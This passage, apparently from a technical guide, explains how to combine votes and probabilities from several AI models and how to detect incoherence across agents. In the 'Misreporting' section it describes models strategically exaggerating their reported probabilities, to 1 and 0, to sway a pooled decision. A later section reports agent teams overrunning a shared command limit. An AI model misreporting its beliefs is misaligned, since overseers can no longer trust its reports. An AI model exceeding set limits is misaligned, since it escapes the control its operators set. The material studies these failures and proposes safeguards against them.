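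A team has a stronger reason to talk when each member knows something the others don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

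Most of these groups did worse than a coin toss, as the jury theorem predicts for voters who are each more likely to be wrong than right. Adding agents with the same shared facts would make the majority less accurate. If one model on the release committee has read the security audit and another has read the crash reports, the company should have them exchange the documents, or give them all to one model, before anyone votes.

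### When copies can produce something new

A majority vote picks one of the answers that the models have already given. Other ways of combining answers can create one that no copy would give by itself. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study this with a mathematical model of a designer who prompts several copies of one AI model. The prompts can describe only broad features of the desired output, and the AI model has limits on what it can produce. Combining outputs can then help in three ways:

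- It can remove a side effect that the AI model cannot avoid ("feasibility expansion"). Suppose every list of real flaws that the model writes also contains false alarms, but two prompts lead to different false alarms. Keeping only the items that appear on both lists leaves the real flaws.
- It can join qualities that no available prompt elicits together ("support expansion"). One copy looks for security flaws, another for slow code, and the system merges their lists.
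- It can isolate something that the AI model could produce but that no available prompt would make it choose ("binding set contraction"). Suppose the prompts reward reports that look thorough, and padding raises that score more than substance does, but the model can't write padding without some substance to pad. Every prompt then yields a mixture. If two prompts lead to different padding, the overlap between the reports is pure substance.

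Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that a combination that does none of these three things adds nothing to what one copy can produce, however good or bad the prompts are. The first always adds something, while the other two do so only under stricter conditions. A majority vote between complete answers therefore never expands the range of outputs, since one copy has already produced the winner, and can only make a good answer more reliable.

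They illustrate the second mechanism by asking GPT-4o-mini for lists of research papers, using prompts that could mention only "computer science theory" and "economics". Merging the lists from two prompts gave 43% papers on computational complexity and 47% on macroeconomics. The closest any single prompt came was 74% and 0%. But when prompts could name the two narrower subjects, a single prompt produced an even split. The finding that no single prompt matches the merged lists therefore applies only to prompts limited to the two broad terms, and a more precise prompt is worth trying before adding a second copy of the model.

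### Choosing between voting, weighting and deferring

A builder can test whether more votes add accuracy on a few hundred cases whose correct answers are known. For the release committee, these could be past versions of the software whose flaws later became known.

1. Run every model separately on the cases, without discussion, and record which answers are wrong.
2. Calculate the average error correlation and the effective number of votes. Kohli found that the estimate settles down at about 200 cases, and advises caution if the effective number is less than half the actual number.
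3. Choose the best single model on one half of the cases, then compare it with the committee on the other half. This avoids rewarding a model that was merely lucky. The comparison should also allow both sides the same computing budget, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.
4. Pick the simplest rule that wins on the second half.

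Two hundred cases are enough to estimate the correlation but not to distinguish competitors with similar accuracy. An accuracy of 80% measured on 200 cases has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

Plain voting suits models that have similar accuracy and mostly independent errors. If accuracy differs, the best weight for an independent voter is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability of being right. For models that are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The first model outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always matches its answer. If its accuracy were 80%, its weight would be 1.39, and the other two could outvote it when they agreed.

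That last result depends on the models voting independently. If the two weaker models always give the same answer, they amount to one voter, and letting them overrule the first lowers the committee's accuracy from 80% to 70%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that rules that assume independence can count such agreement twice and choose the wrong answer with near certainty. The paper's own method, which adjusts for correlation, beat the standard rules on three datasets with six AI judges. In Kohli's results, however, the more stable weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, and weights based on the correlations themselves helped on one dataset and did harm on another. Weighting is worth using only if it improves accuracy on cases that weren't used to set the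 weights.

If the best single model still wins, the company should defer to it and save the cost of the others. It may need a different expert for each kind of question. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best judge of whether a summary stuck to its source but one of the worst at judging whether the summary was complete. A system that chose a new jury for each case beat the best single judge on every dataset for this task. This is the best evidence here for panels, but the improvement came from predicting which judges to trust in each case, not from counting more votes.

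## Combining probabilities

A committee that reports probabilities instead of votes avoids the discursive dilemma. If each yes in the earlier vote counts as a probability of 1 and each no as 0, the averages are 2/3 for "secure", 2/3 for "well tested" and 1/3 for both together, which are coherent. But there are several reasonable ways to combine probabilities, and they give different answers.

### Three pools

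Statisticians call a rule for combining probabilities a pool. Suppose Model 1 puts the chance of a serious flaw at 0.9 and Model 2 puts it at 0.5.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the models' probabilities. For any event A,

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

where the weights are at least 0 and sum to 1. With equal weights, the two reports give 0.70.

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, rescaled to sum to one. It applies to outcomes, the most detailed possibilities that the models distinguish. For each outcome x,

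P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

where c is whatever number makes the total 1. With equal weights, "flaw" gets √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.671 and "no flaw" gets √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.224. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 for a flaw.

The multiplicative pool multiplies the probabilities without taking a root:

P(x) = c × P₀(x) × P₁(x) × … × Pₙ(x)

P₀ is a fixed distribution that corrects for the models' initial beliefs. If P₀ gives every outcome the same probability, "flaw" gets 0.45 and "no flaw" gets 0.05 before normalization, so the pooled probability of a flaw is 0.90.

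Odds make the last two pools easier to calculate. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so the models' odds are 9 and 1. The logarithmic pool takes their geometric mean, 3, and the multiplicative pool takes their product, 9.

Under the utilities used earlier, the company should hold the software back if the chance of a flaw is above 25%, so here all three pools lead to the same decision. If the reports were 0.45 and 0.10 instead, the linear pool would give 0.275, and the company would hold the software back. The other two pools would give 0.23 and 0.08, and the company would release it.

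### The condition behind each pool

The linear pool follows from two conditions. The first is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the models' probabilities for that event. The second is that if all the models have the same distribution, the pool adopts it. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that when there are at least three outcomes, only linear pools meet both conditions (Dietrich and List 2014, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*). This is because the probabilities of incompatible events add up. If a and b list the models' probabilities for two incompatible events, and a rule G turns each list into a pooled probability, then G(a + b) must equal G(a) + G(b). The only functions on probabilities with this property are weighted sums. The second condition then requires the weights to sum to 1.

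This condition lets a coordinator pool one event at a time, and it prevents anyone from changing the pooled chance of a flaw by adding other events to the list. For yes-or-no judgments, only dictatorship satisfies the corresponding conditions. Bradley and Wagner showed in 2012 that the same can happen with probabilities if the pooled values must be round numbers, such as multiples of 0.1. A system should therefore avoid rounding its pooled probabilities before it uses them.

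Madansky proposed in 1964 that when all the models learn the same thing, updating before pooling should give the same result as updating after. The logarithmic pool meets this condition. New evidence multiplies each model's odds by the same factor L. The pool raises each factor to that model's weight and multiplies the results, which gives L again because the weights sum to 1. Genest, McConway and Schervish later worked out every pool with this property. The logarithmic pool is not quite the only one, because some pools whose weights vary with the models' opinions also have it. Excluding those takes further technical conditions that Dietrich and List do not find compelling in themselves.

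The multiplicative pool suits models with independent private information. Under this pool, evidence has the same effect whether one model receives it before pooling or the whole committee receives it afterwards. Dietrich proposed the pool in 2010, and Dietrich and List proved that no other pool has this property.

### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose a security scanner raises an alarm with probability 0.8 if the software has a serious flaw and 0.2 if it doesn't. An alarm is then four times as likely if there is a flaw, so it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 4. Both models accept these figures, and the alarm sounds.

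| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.903 | 0.886 |
| Logarithmic | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Multiplicative | 0.973 | 0.993 |

If both models update on the same alarm, the multiplicative pool fails here because it treats the alarm as two pieces of private evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, count it among the pools for which order doesn't matter, but they consider only evidence that is itself one of the events being pooled. If the models assign probabilities to all four combinations of flaw and alarm, the multiplicative pool does give the same answer in both orders, but that answer, 0.993, counts the alarm twice.

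The linear pool's gap allows a Dutch book. Suppose the committee sets its prices by averaging the models' current probabilities, both before and after the scan. Before the scan, its probability for an alarm is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and its probability for a flaw given an alarm is 0.903. A bettor who knows how the committee sets its prices can then do the following:

1. Before the scan, sell the committee a ticket for $903.23 that pays $1,000 if there is a flaw, and promise a refund if no alarm sounds.
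2. Also sell it, for $10.38, a ticket that pays $16.74 if the alarm sounds.
3. If the alarm sounds, buy back the first ticket at the committee's new price, $886.49.

If the alarm sounds, the committee loses $16.74 on the first ticket and collects $16.74 on the second, but ends up down $10.38 because of the second ticket's price. If no alarm sounds, it gets its refund and loses the same $10.38. The bettor can cause this loss without knowing anything about the software.

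The committee can avoid this by pooling the probabilities once and then updating the result on new evidence by Bayes' rule. It can also keep averaging the models' updated probabilities if it changes the weights. Raiffa showed in 1968 that each model's new weight must be proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the evidence. Model 1 gave the alarm a probability of 0.74 and Model 2 gave it 0.50, so the weights become 0.597 and 0.403, and the average of the updated probabilities is 0.903. Elkin and Pettigrew think changing the weights is reasonable because the model that gave the alarm the higher probability now has the better track record, so they don't consider the order problem a decisive objection to linear pooling.

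Averaging can also create correlations that are in none of the models. Suppose Model 1 gives both a flaw and a surge in traffic a probability of 0.9, Model 2 gives both 0.5, and the two events are independent under each model. The average probability that both happen is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, but the averages for the separate events multiply to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If one part of a system averages the joint probabilities and another part multiplies the separate averages, an opponent can sell the system a ticket that pays $1 if both events happen for 53 cents and buy it back for 49. The logarithmic pool keeps these two events independent if the outcomes are their four combinations. But Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that none of the three pools preserves independence in every case, unless the pool just copies one model's probabilities.

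### Zeros and split outcomes

If one model gives an outcome probability 0, so does the logarithmic pool, however confident the other models are. A very small probability has nearly the same effect. If two models put the chance of a flaw at 0.9 and a third puts it at one in a million, the logarithmic pool gives about 4%, while the linear pool gives 60%. The multiplicative pool has the same weakness as the logarithmic pool. Language models can easily produce such extreme figures, so a builder should limit the reported probabilities, for example to between 1% and 99%. With those limits, the logarithmic pool would give 48% in this example.

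The logarithmic pool also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose the outcomes are "no flaw", "security flaw" and "performance flaw", and the models assign them probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The geometric means are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 0.9, so the pooled chance of no flaw is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. If the only outcomes are "flaw" and "no flaw", it is 0.50. Both models put the chance of no flaw at one half, but with three outcomes the pool raises it because they disagree about which kind of flaw is likely. The multiplicative pool raises it further, to 0.76.

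By each model's own probabilities, the plain average, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), has a lower expected squared error than the logarithmic pool's answer. Pettigrew proved in 2019 that, for a wide class of accuracy measures, some alternative has higher expected accuracy by every member's probabilities exactly when the pooled distribution is not a weighted average of the members' distributions.

The squared error of the equal-weight average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. If there is a flaw, the reports of 0.9 and 0.5 have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the pooled 0.70 has a squared error of 0.09. When members disagree, the pooled estimate therefore always has a lower squared error than a randomly chosen member has in expectation, though it may do worse than the best member.

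### When the models have different evidence

Suppose only Model 2 sees the scanner's alarm, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The logarithmic pool of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.86, below the 0.923 that the committee would reach by pooling first and then updating on the alarm. The pool is lower because equal weights take the square root of the alarm's likelihood ratio. Elkin and Pettigrew show the same effect with two people who watch different tosses of one coin. If one sees 20 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 80 in 200, the logarithmic pool treats the evidence as 50 heads in 150 tosses, while the multiplicative pool counts all 300 tosses.

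The multiplicative pool needs to know where the models started. If two models began with the same odds, the pooled odds are the product of their present odds divided by the starting odds. With n models, the divisor is the starting odds to the power n − 1. The reports of 0.9 and 0.5 can therefore mean very different things:

| Shared starting probability of a flaw | What the models' evidence showed | Multiplicative pool |
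|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | both found signs of a flaw | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | only Model 1 found anything | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | only Model 2 found anything, and it was reassuring | 0.50 |

A pool that multiplies reports without this correction counts the starting probability once for every model. With the correction, two models that start at 0.5 and each report 0.9 give a pooled probability of 0.99. That is correct if their evidence is independent, but far too high if both reports are based on the same scan.

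*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg 2025) gives a different argument for multiplying. Suppose a coordinator reads one model's opinion on whether there is a flaw, adjusts its other beliefs to match, and then reads another model's opinion on whether users will see crashes. The coordinator starts at 40% for a flaw and 50% for crashes, with a 30% chance of both. The first model's probability for a flaw is 80%, and the second's for crashes is 60%. If the coordinator averages each opinion with its own, it ends at 59% for crashes when it reads about the flaw first and 63% when it reads about crashes first. If it multiplies, it ends at 72% either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplying is the only rule for which the order doesn't affect the result, among rules that are continuous, treat both parties alike, give 50% when both parties are at 50%, and give a higher result when one party's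 probability rises while the other's stays at 50%. Their argument covers parties that are equally competent and well informed.

As with voting, it is often simpler to share the evidence first. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that pooling private evidence this way requires each member's probability for every outcome, which may be harder to collect than the evidence itself. Pooling the models' conclusions makes sense mainly when their documents are too long or too confidential to share.

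### Choosing the weights

In a linear pool, each model needs one weight for the whole set of outcomes. Giving each model more weight on the events it predicts best can make the pool incoherent. Suppose the two models report (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and the system uses Model 1's probability for security flaws and Model 2's for performance flaws. The pooled probabilities are then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 1.3.

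Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, consider rules under which the result for two merged groups always lies strictly between the groups' separate results. Under such a rule, unless all the results lie on one line, each member must have a fixed weight relative to the others, whoever else is in the group. If a committee is made of smaller teams, its builder therefore can't raise a model's relative weight just because the model has joined a different team.

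The weights can be learned from past cases. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known, for example by its squared error or by the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* matches each scoring rule with a pool, pairing squared error with the linear pool and the logarithmic score with the logarithmic pool. When the pool matches the scoring rule, a simple procedure that adjusts the weights slightly after each case will score nearly as well over many cases as the best fixed weights.

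The total of the weights also affects the result. With two models, weights that sum to 1 give the logarithmic pool, and weights of 1 each give the multiplicative pool with a uniform P₀. Models whose evidence partly overlaps fall between these cases, and Dietrich and List note that neither pool is then justified and that the correct one is more complicated. A practical approximation is to fit the total to past cases as well. With weights of 0.7 each, for example, reports of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.82.

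### Misreporting

Exaggerated reports can shift an average of probabilities, as they can an average of other quantities. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove that when models assign probabilities to more than a single proposition and its negation, every pool that respects complete agreement is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. The proof first shows that a pool safe from manipulation would have to set each event's probability using only the reports on that event. This makes it a linear pool, which is open to exaggeration unless one model has all the weight. Taking the median report resists exaggeration, but the resulting probabilities are guaranteed to be coherent only for a single proposition and its negation.

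In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) study how misreporting affects a decision when members want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. Suppose the company splits a fixed budget between preparing for a flaw and preparing for a smooth release, in proportion to the average of the probabilities the models report. Each model's utility is the logarithm of the money available for the event that occurs, so each wants the average to equal the probability it actually believes.

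Model 1 assigns a probability of 0.9 and Model 2 assigns 0.5. Honest reports would average 0.7, which is too low for Model 1, so it reports 1. Model 2 then reports 0 to bring the average down to 0.5, and Model 1 can't go any higher. The committee acts on 0.5, just as it would if it ignored Model 1, and to an observer the two models appear certain of opposite things. Exaggeration would be even more powerful under the logarithmic pool, because a single report of 0 makes the combined probability 0.

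Models that don't know one another's opinions may find this harder. For the rest, the remedy suggested for votes still applies. Each model's reward should depend on the accuracy of its own reports, measured here with a scoring rule, and the committee's decision should not affect it.

### Which pool to use

| Situation | Pool | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| All the models have read the same material | logarithmic | fix the list of outcomes in advance and limit extreme reports |
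| Each model has independent evidence that it can't share | multiplicative | divide out the shared starting probability |
| The result should represent the models' range of opinion, or the list of outcomes may change | linear | when evidence arrives, update the pooled probabilities by Bayes' rule |

Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss keeping every model's distribution instead of merging them. This meets all the conditions on their list, including those that the three pools fail, but it doesn't always produce a decision. If the models put the chance of a flaw at 0.5 and 0.9, the company can hold the software back without pooling, because both figures are above its 25% limit. If the figures are 0.2 and 0.3, one on each side of the limit, the company still has to choose a pool.

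The logarithmic pool is the best default for the release committee, whose models read the same code and test results. The company should switch to the linear pool if it can't settle on a list of outcomes or can't trust every model to avoid extreme reports. It should use the multiplicative pool only if it has checked that the models' evidence is independent, since multiplying shared evidence can turn a moderate suspicion into near certainty.

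## Combining answers from components that each see part of the question

Every pool in the last section needs a probability from every model for every outcome. Many systems instead send each part of a question to a different specialist and combine the answers. This is how two coherent components produced probabilities that added up to 1.2 in the earlier election example.

One component gave the Republicans a 0.6 probability of winning, and the other gave the Democrats 0.6. If only these two parties can win, each component would have given the opposing party 0.4, but the system asked each component about only one party. Using both answers, the system would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Republicans win, and 60 cents for a matching ticket on the Democrats. It would spend $1.20 and get back $1, losing 20 cents whichever party won.

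The two probabilities should sum to 1, and they exceed this by 0.2. Taking half of the excess from each gives 0.5 and 0.5, the nearest coherent answer. Its distance from the original answer is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. Kotawala calls this distance the compositional residual. For any set of combined probabilities p₁, …, pₘ it is

ε = the smallest value of √((p₁ − r₁)² + … + (pₘ − rₘ)²) over all coherent r₁, …, rₘ

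The residual is zero exactly when the combined answers are coherent. It also limits the sure loss from a Dutch book. If an opponent trades at most one $1 ticket on each of m questions, the loss is at most √m × ε. In the election example, this limit is √2 × 0.14 = 0.20, which equals the sure loss.

### The set of coherent answers

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the geometry of coherent answers. The coherent sets of probabilities form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each set is a weighted average of the polytope's corners, and each corner is one way the world could turn out. For the release committee's questions (is the software secure, is it well tested, is it both?), the corners are the four consistent sets of yes-or-no answers, written with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The corners are easy to list, but it is harder to work out the faces,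 which give the inequalities that a program would check.

For the committee's answers to be coherent, the probability that the software is both secure and well tested can't exceed either individual probability and must be at least their sum minus 1. Suppose a security specialist reports 0.9 for "secure", a testing specialist reports 0.9 for "well tested", and a third model reports 0.6 for "both". Given the first two answers, the third should be at least 0.8. An opponent can sell the committee the first two tickets for $1.80 and buy the third from it for 60 cents, and the committee then loses at least 20 cents whatever the software is like. The nearest coherent answers are 0.83, 0.83 and 0.67, and the residual is about 0.12.

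The inconsistency affects the decision. Under the utilities used earlier, the company should release the software if it is more than 75% likely to be good. A coordinator that uses the two specialists' figures gets at least 80% and releases it, while one that uses the third model's figure gets 60% and holds it back.

### When coherent components are enough

Kotawala proves a theorem that compares two sets. The first contains every combination of answers in which each component's own answers are coherent. The second contains every combination that is coherent as a whole. If the two sets are the same, coherent components always give a coherent composite. If the first set is larger, it includes a combination that is incoherent as a whole, and the system produces that combination when each component gives its own coherent part of it.

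So incoherence can arise only where a logical constraint links questions that different components answer. If one component estimates the chance of a flaw in the payment code and another estimates the chance that a competitor will launch a product this week, any two probabilities they give are coherent together. The same is true for a flaw and a rise in customer complaints, even though a flaw makes complaints more likely. A residual of zero therefore shows only that the probabilities could all belong to one distribution, which may be implausible.

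Averaging complete sets of answers avoids the fault. In the election example, the components' full answers are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which average to (0.5, 0.5). The linear pool stays coherent because an average of points in a polytope stays inside it, and the logarithmic pool does because it produces a complete distribution. Sending each question to one specialist is the extreme case of choosing a linear pool's weights separately for each event, which can make the pool incoherent.

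Averaging requires every component to answer every question. With four components and ten questions, that means 40 answers, compared with 10 if one component answers each question. Each specialist also has to answer questions outside its field, perhaps without the relevant documents.

### How often the fault occurs

Kotawala measured the residual on 469 groups of logically related forecasting questions. Some came from an existing test of forecasters' consistency and the rest from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B answered the questions. A program first moved each model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, so any remaining incoherence had to come from combining models. It then assigned each question to one of the four models at random. Four rounds of assignment gave 1,876 combined answers.

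| Relation between the questions | Share incoherent | Mean residual, four models | Mean residual, four runs of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several outcomes, exactly one of which will occur | 94% | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| An event and its negation | 66% | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| Two events and "at least one of them" | 43% | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| Two events and "both of them" | 33% | 0.054 | 0.019 |

The last two columns cover only part of the questions. In the last column, a control, separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models. Between 22% and 60% of the residual remained, so a builder can't avoid the fault by using the same model throughout. Taking 32 samples per question instead of 8 hardly changed the residuals of a panel of three models, which suggests that random variation between samples is not the main cause.

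The size of the residual depends on how much the components disagree. For a set of outcomes of which exactly one will occur, the expected squared residual under random assignment equals the average variance of the components' answers, as long as the repair doesn't push any probability below zero. The two components in the election example answer 0.6 and 0.4 on each question, a variance of 0.01. Half of the possible assignments are coherent and the other half have a squared residual of 0.02, so the average is also 0.01. In the experiments, such predictions came within 7% of the observed value for three of the four relations and were about 20% too high for "both of them". A builder can therefore estimate the residual from a sample of the models' answers before deciding how to route questions. The residual is smaller when the models are similar, although similarity also makes a vote among them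 less informative.

Better models reduced the residual but did not eliminate it. Kotawala repeated the test on the Polymarket questions with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The share of incoherent answers was 97.8% of 268, slightly higher than before, but the mean residual on these questions fell from 0.118 to 0.072. The mean residual is more informative than the share, because even a tiny disagreement makes an answer incoherent. Only 26% of the residuals were above 0.10. Newer models, or the same ones with reasoning turned on, may do better.

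### What the incoherence costs

The earlier result that repair brings probabilities closer to the truth also implies that, if the constraints are right, repair reduces the total squared error by at least ε², whatever happens. In the election example, the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whoever wins, while the repaired probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total of 0.50. The difference of 0.02 equals ε², since ε is about 0.14.

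Kotawala simulated 1,770 bets on questions with known answers, splitting each stake among the outcomes in proportion to the combined probabilities. Repairing the probabilities before betting raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115, equivalent to about 12% more money per bet. This average rose by 0.22 for the quarter of bets with the largest residuals and did not rise for the half with the smallest.

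These gains almost vanish when the bettor's own rules make the probabilities coherent. On the 1,252 bets with a single winning outcome, repair gained 0.168 for the proportional bettor but only 0.006, which could be chance, for bettors with such rules. Even the proportional bettor avoids the sure loss of a Dutch book, because it stakes exactly 100% of the money. The experiment shows that uncorrected answers can lead to poor bets, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how the next program uses them.

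### Comparing the fixes

Kotawala tried several fixes, mostly on questions with three or four possible outcomes. The baselines differ because the tests used different subsets and panels.

| Fix | Mean residual before | Mean residual after | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each specialist web search results | 0.260 | 0.283 | one search per specialist |
| Tell each specialist the constraint | 0.260 | 0.066 | none |
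| Have a language model merge the answers | 0.214 | 0.028 | one model call |
| Let Claude Haiku 4.5 plan and question specialists repeatedly | 0.235 | 0.009 | nearly 5 times the calls |
| Let GPT-5.5 do the same | 0.235 | 0 | about 7 times the calls |
| Compute the nearest coherent answer | 0.214 | 0 | about a millisecond |

Web search made 20 of 30 groups worse. For a question about the world's population in mid-2027, every specialist found similar United Nations estimates and gave its own bracket a probability of about 0.7. These probabilities summed to 2.22, compared with 1.25 without the search. Searching can give a specialist more evidence about one outcome, but not the probabilities that the other specialists have assigned to theirs.

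Telling specialists about the alternatives helped much more, and most of the improvement seems to have come from the list of outcomes. In a separate test on 100 groups, the list cut the mean residual from 0.235 to 0.090. Adding an instruction that the probabilities must sum to 1 lowered it to 0.081, a difference that could be due to chance. Prompts and merging by a language model also made some nearly coherent answers worse, so a system should use them only when the residual is large.

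The last fix is a geometric projection. For outcomes that must sum to 1, it subtracts the same amount from each probability, sets any that would become negative to zero, and adjusts the rest so that the total is still 1. When several constraints overlap, the program satisfies them one after another and repeats the cycle until the numbers settle. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* used this method, called alternating projections, in 2006 to reconcile a panel's forecasts. It built on Osherson and Vardi's principle that the panel should adopt coherent forecasts close to the ones it received.

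The comparison favours projection, as Kotawala acknowledges, because the program receives the constraints in a form it can compute with, while the language models have to work from text. If the constraints appear only in a free-form conversation between agents, someone has to extract them first, and there is no general method for this yet. The routing was also mostly simulated. When a language model chose the specialists and wrote their instructions, the mean residual on 20 groups was 0.113, about half of what random assignment gave, though all 20 answers were incoherent. The size of the residual in deployed systems is unknown.

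Projection can also produce strange numbers. In the worst case in the experiments, the question was which of four sectors would have the largest American AI start-up IPO of 2026. The specialists gave their sectors probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50. Projection subtracts about 0.37 from each, leaving the first sector with under 2%. Dividing each number by the total would have given that sector 16%. Both results are coherent, but there is little evidence for either. When the residual is this large, the system should ask the question again with all four outcomes in view.

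### Budgets that no component owns

The same fault affects limits on what agents may do. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing. Each checks that spending 6 would stay within the budget, and together they spend 12. Each check was correct given the spending that agent tracked, which was only its own.

Heng tested this with teams of agents running GPT-6 Sol on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark that gives the planner, the executor and the verifier different permissions. The team could run at most 20 commands in total. There were five runs under each arrangement:

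| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that can see the current total | 4 of 5 |
| Program that refuses any command after the twentieth | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

Showing agents the total reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29 but didn't keep the agents within the limit. Enforcing the limit did, with no sign that the teams achieved less. Five runs on one task are enough to show a clear difference between displaying a limit and enforcing it, but too few to compare refusal with quotas.

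Kotawala's theorem explains why quotas work. Once each agent has its own share, any combination of spending that stays within the separate limits also stays within the total. However, one agent can't use what another leaves unspent.

An enforced limit must also count the actions it is meant to restrict. In an earlier round of Heng's tests, the program applied the limit to an internal ledger, and the teams still issued between 22 and 67 shell commands when only 20 were allowed.

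### Conversions that fail around a loop

Checking components in pairs can miss some contradictions. Suppose the payment and login teams must use the same data format, as must the login and search teams, but the payment and search teams must use different ones. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. A theorem from database research, which Heng applies to agents, states that checking pairs is always enough when the overlaps between components form a tree. This includes chains, and teams in which every agent reconciles its work only with a central coordinator that holds all the shared information. If the overlaps form a loop, checking pairs may not be enough.

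Conversions between units can fail in the same way. In Heng's example, a design agent converts the length of a beam from 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres. A fabrication agent converts this to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches. A cost agent then converts the inches back to metres, which gives 1.016. Each conversion looks plausible by itself, and the error shows only when the final length is compared with the original.

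A network of reversible conversions is consistent exactly when every loop returns each value unchanged. A program can check this without following every loop. It can choose a set of links that connects all the agents without forming a loop, carry one value along those links, and compare the results across each remaining link. For a connected network, the number of comparisons is the number of links minus the number of agents, plus one. If five agents all exchange data with one another, the network has 10 links and 37 loops, but checking it takes only six comparisons.

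To see whether such errors occur in practice, Heng examined the output of programs that match terms between seven vocabularies for describing academic conferences. In 23 of 45 networks produced between 2018 and 2024, a chain of "same as" links joined two different terms from one vocabulary, although no pair of vocabularies showed a conflict. Such a chain may indicate an error but doesn't prove one, since two terms in one vocabulary could mean the same thing.

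Language models also produced such conflicts when each call saw only some of the candidate links. A single agent that saw all the links left no conflicts in 40 tasks. When separate calls each handled one pair of vocabularies, 9 of the 40 merged results contained a hidden conflict. Checking each pair separately found none of these conflicts, but checking the whole network found all nine.

Repair was less successful. The program notified every agent on a conflicting chain, and each agent dropped its own link. They removed 47 links to resolve nine conflicts, and the overall accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774. Probabilities are easier to repair because they can all be adjusted slightly, while a link must be either kept or removed. Heng proves that finding the smallest set of changes is computationally hard in general, even for "same or opposite" labels.

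None of these checks can supply a fact that every component lacks. If all the agents have recorded a budget of $10,000 and none knows that a manager has cut it to $5,000, their records still agree. In another of Heng's experiments, the model had to identify the current version of a file from three equally likely answers, using a log whose last entry was hidden. With more reasoning, a second agent or a vote among five samples, it still got only 12 to 17 out of 40 right, not significantly better than guessing. Adding one sentence that named the current version raised the score to 40 out of 40.

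### A check to run while the system works

These results suggest a routine for any system that divides questions among specialists:

1. List the constraints that cross between components. These include outcomes that must sum to 1, events and their negations, combined events such as "secure and well tested", and questions that two components both answer. Budgets and conversions belong on the list too. If the components return their answers in fixed fields, a builder can attach the constraints to those fields.
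2. Before using the answers, confirm that the facts behind them haven't changed. In Heng's tests on simulated customer service, ordinary policy checks let through all ten actions that relied on an outdated figure, while a check on whether the figure had changed stopped every one.
3. Compute the residual for the probabilities, and compare the values around each independent loop of conversions. For budgets, have a program refuse any action that would exceed the total, or divide the total into quotas.
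4. Log the residual, repair the answers, or abstain and pass the case to a person or a more careful process.

The choice in the last step depends on the size of the residual and on what is at stake. In Kotawala's betting data, a threshold of 0.15 flagged a quarter of the bets and caught 91% of the most costly ones, while a threshold of 0.22 flagged 14% and caught about half of the most costly ones. The lower threshold suits a system in which repair takes few resources, and the higher one suits a system that sends each flagged case to a person. Other systems will need thresholds based on their own past cases.

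A small residual can still matter near a decision boundary. The release committee's answers of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 have a residual of 0.12, below both thresholds, yet they support opposite decisions depending on which figures the coordinator uses. The repaired chance that the software is good is 67%, so the company would hold it back. Before relying on that number, the company should ask why the third model's answer is so much more pessimistic than the two specialists' answers, since that model may have detected a problem they missed.

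## Combining goals, and goals together with beliefs

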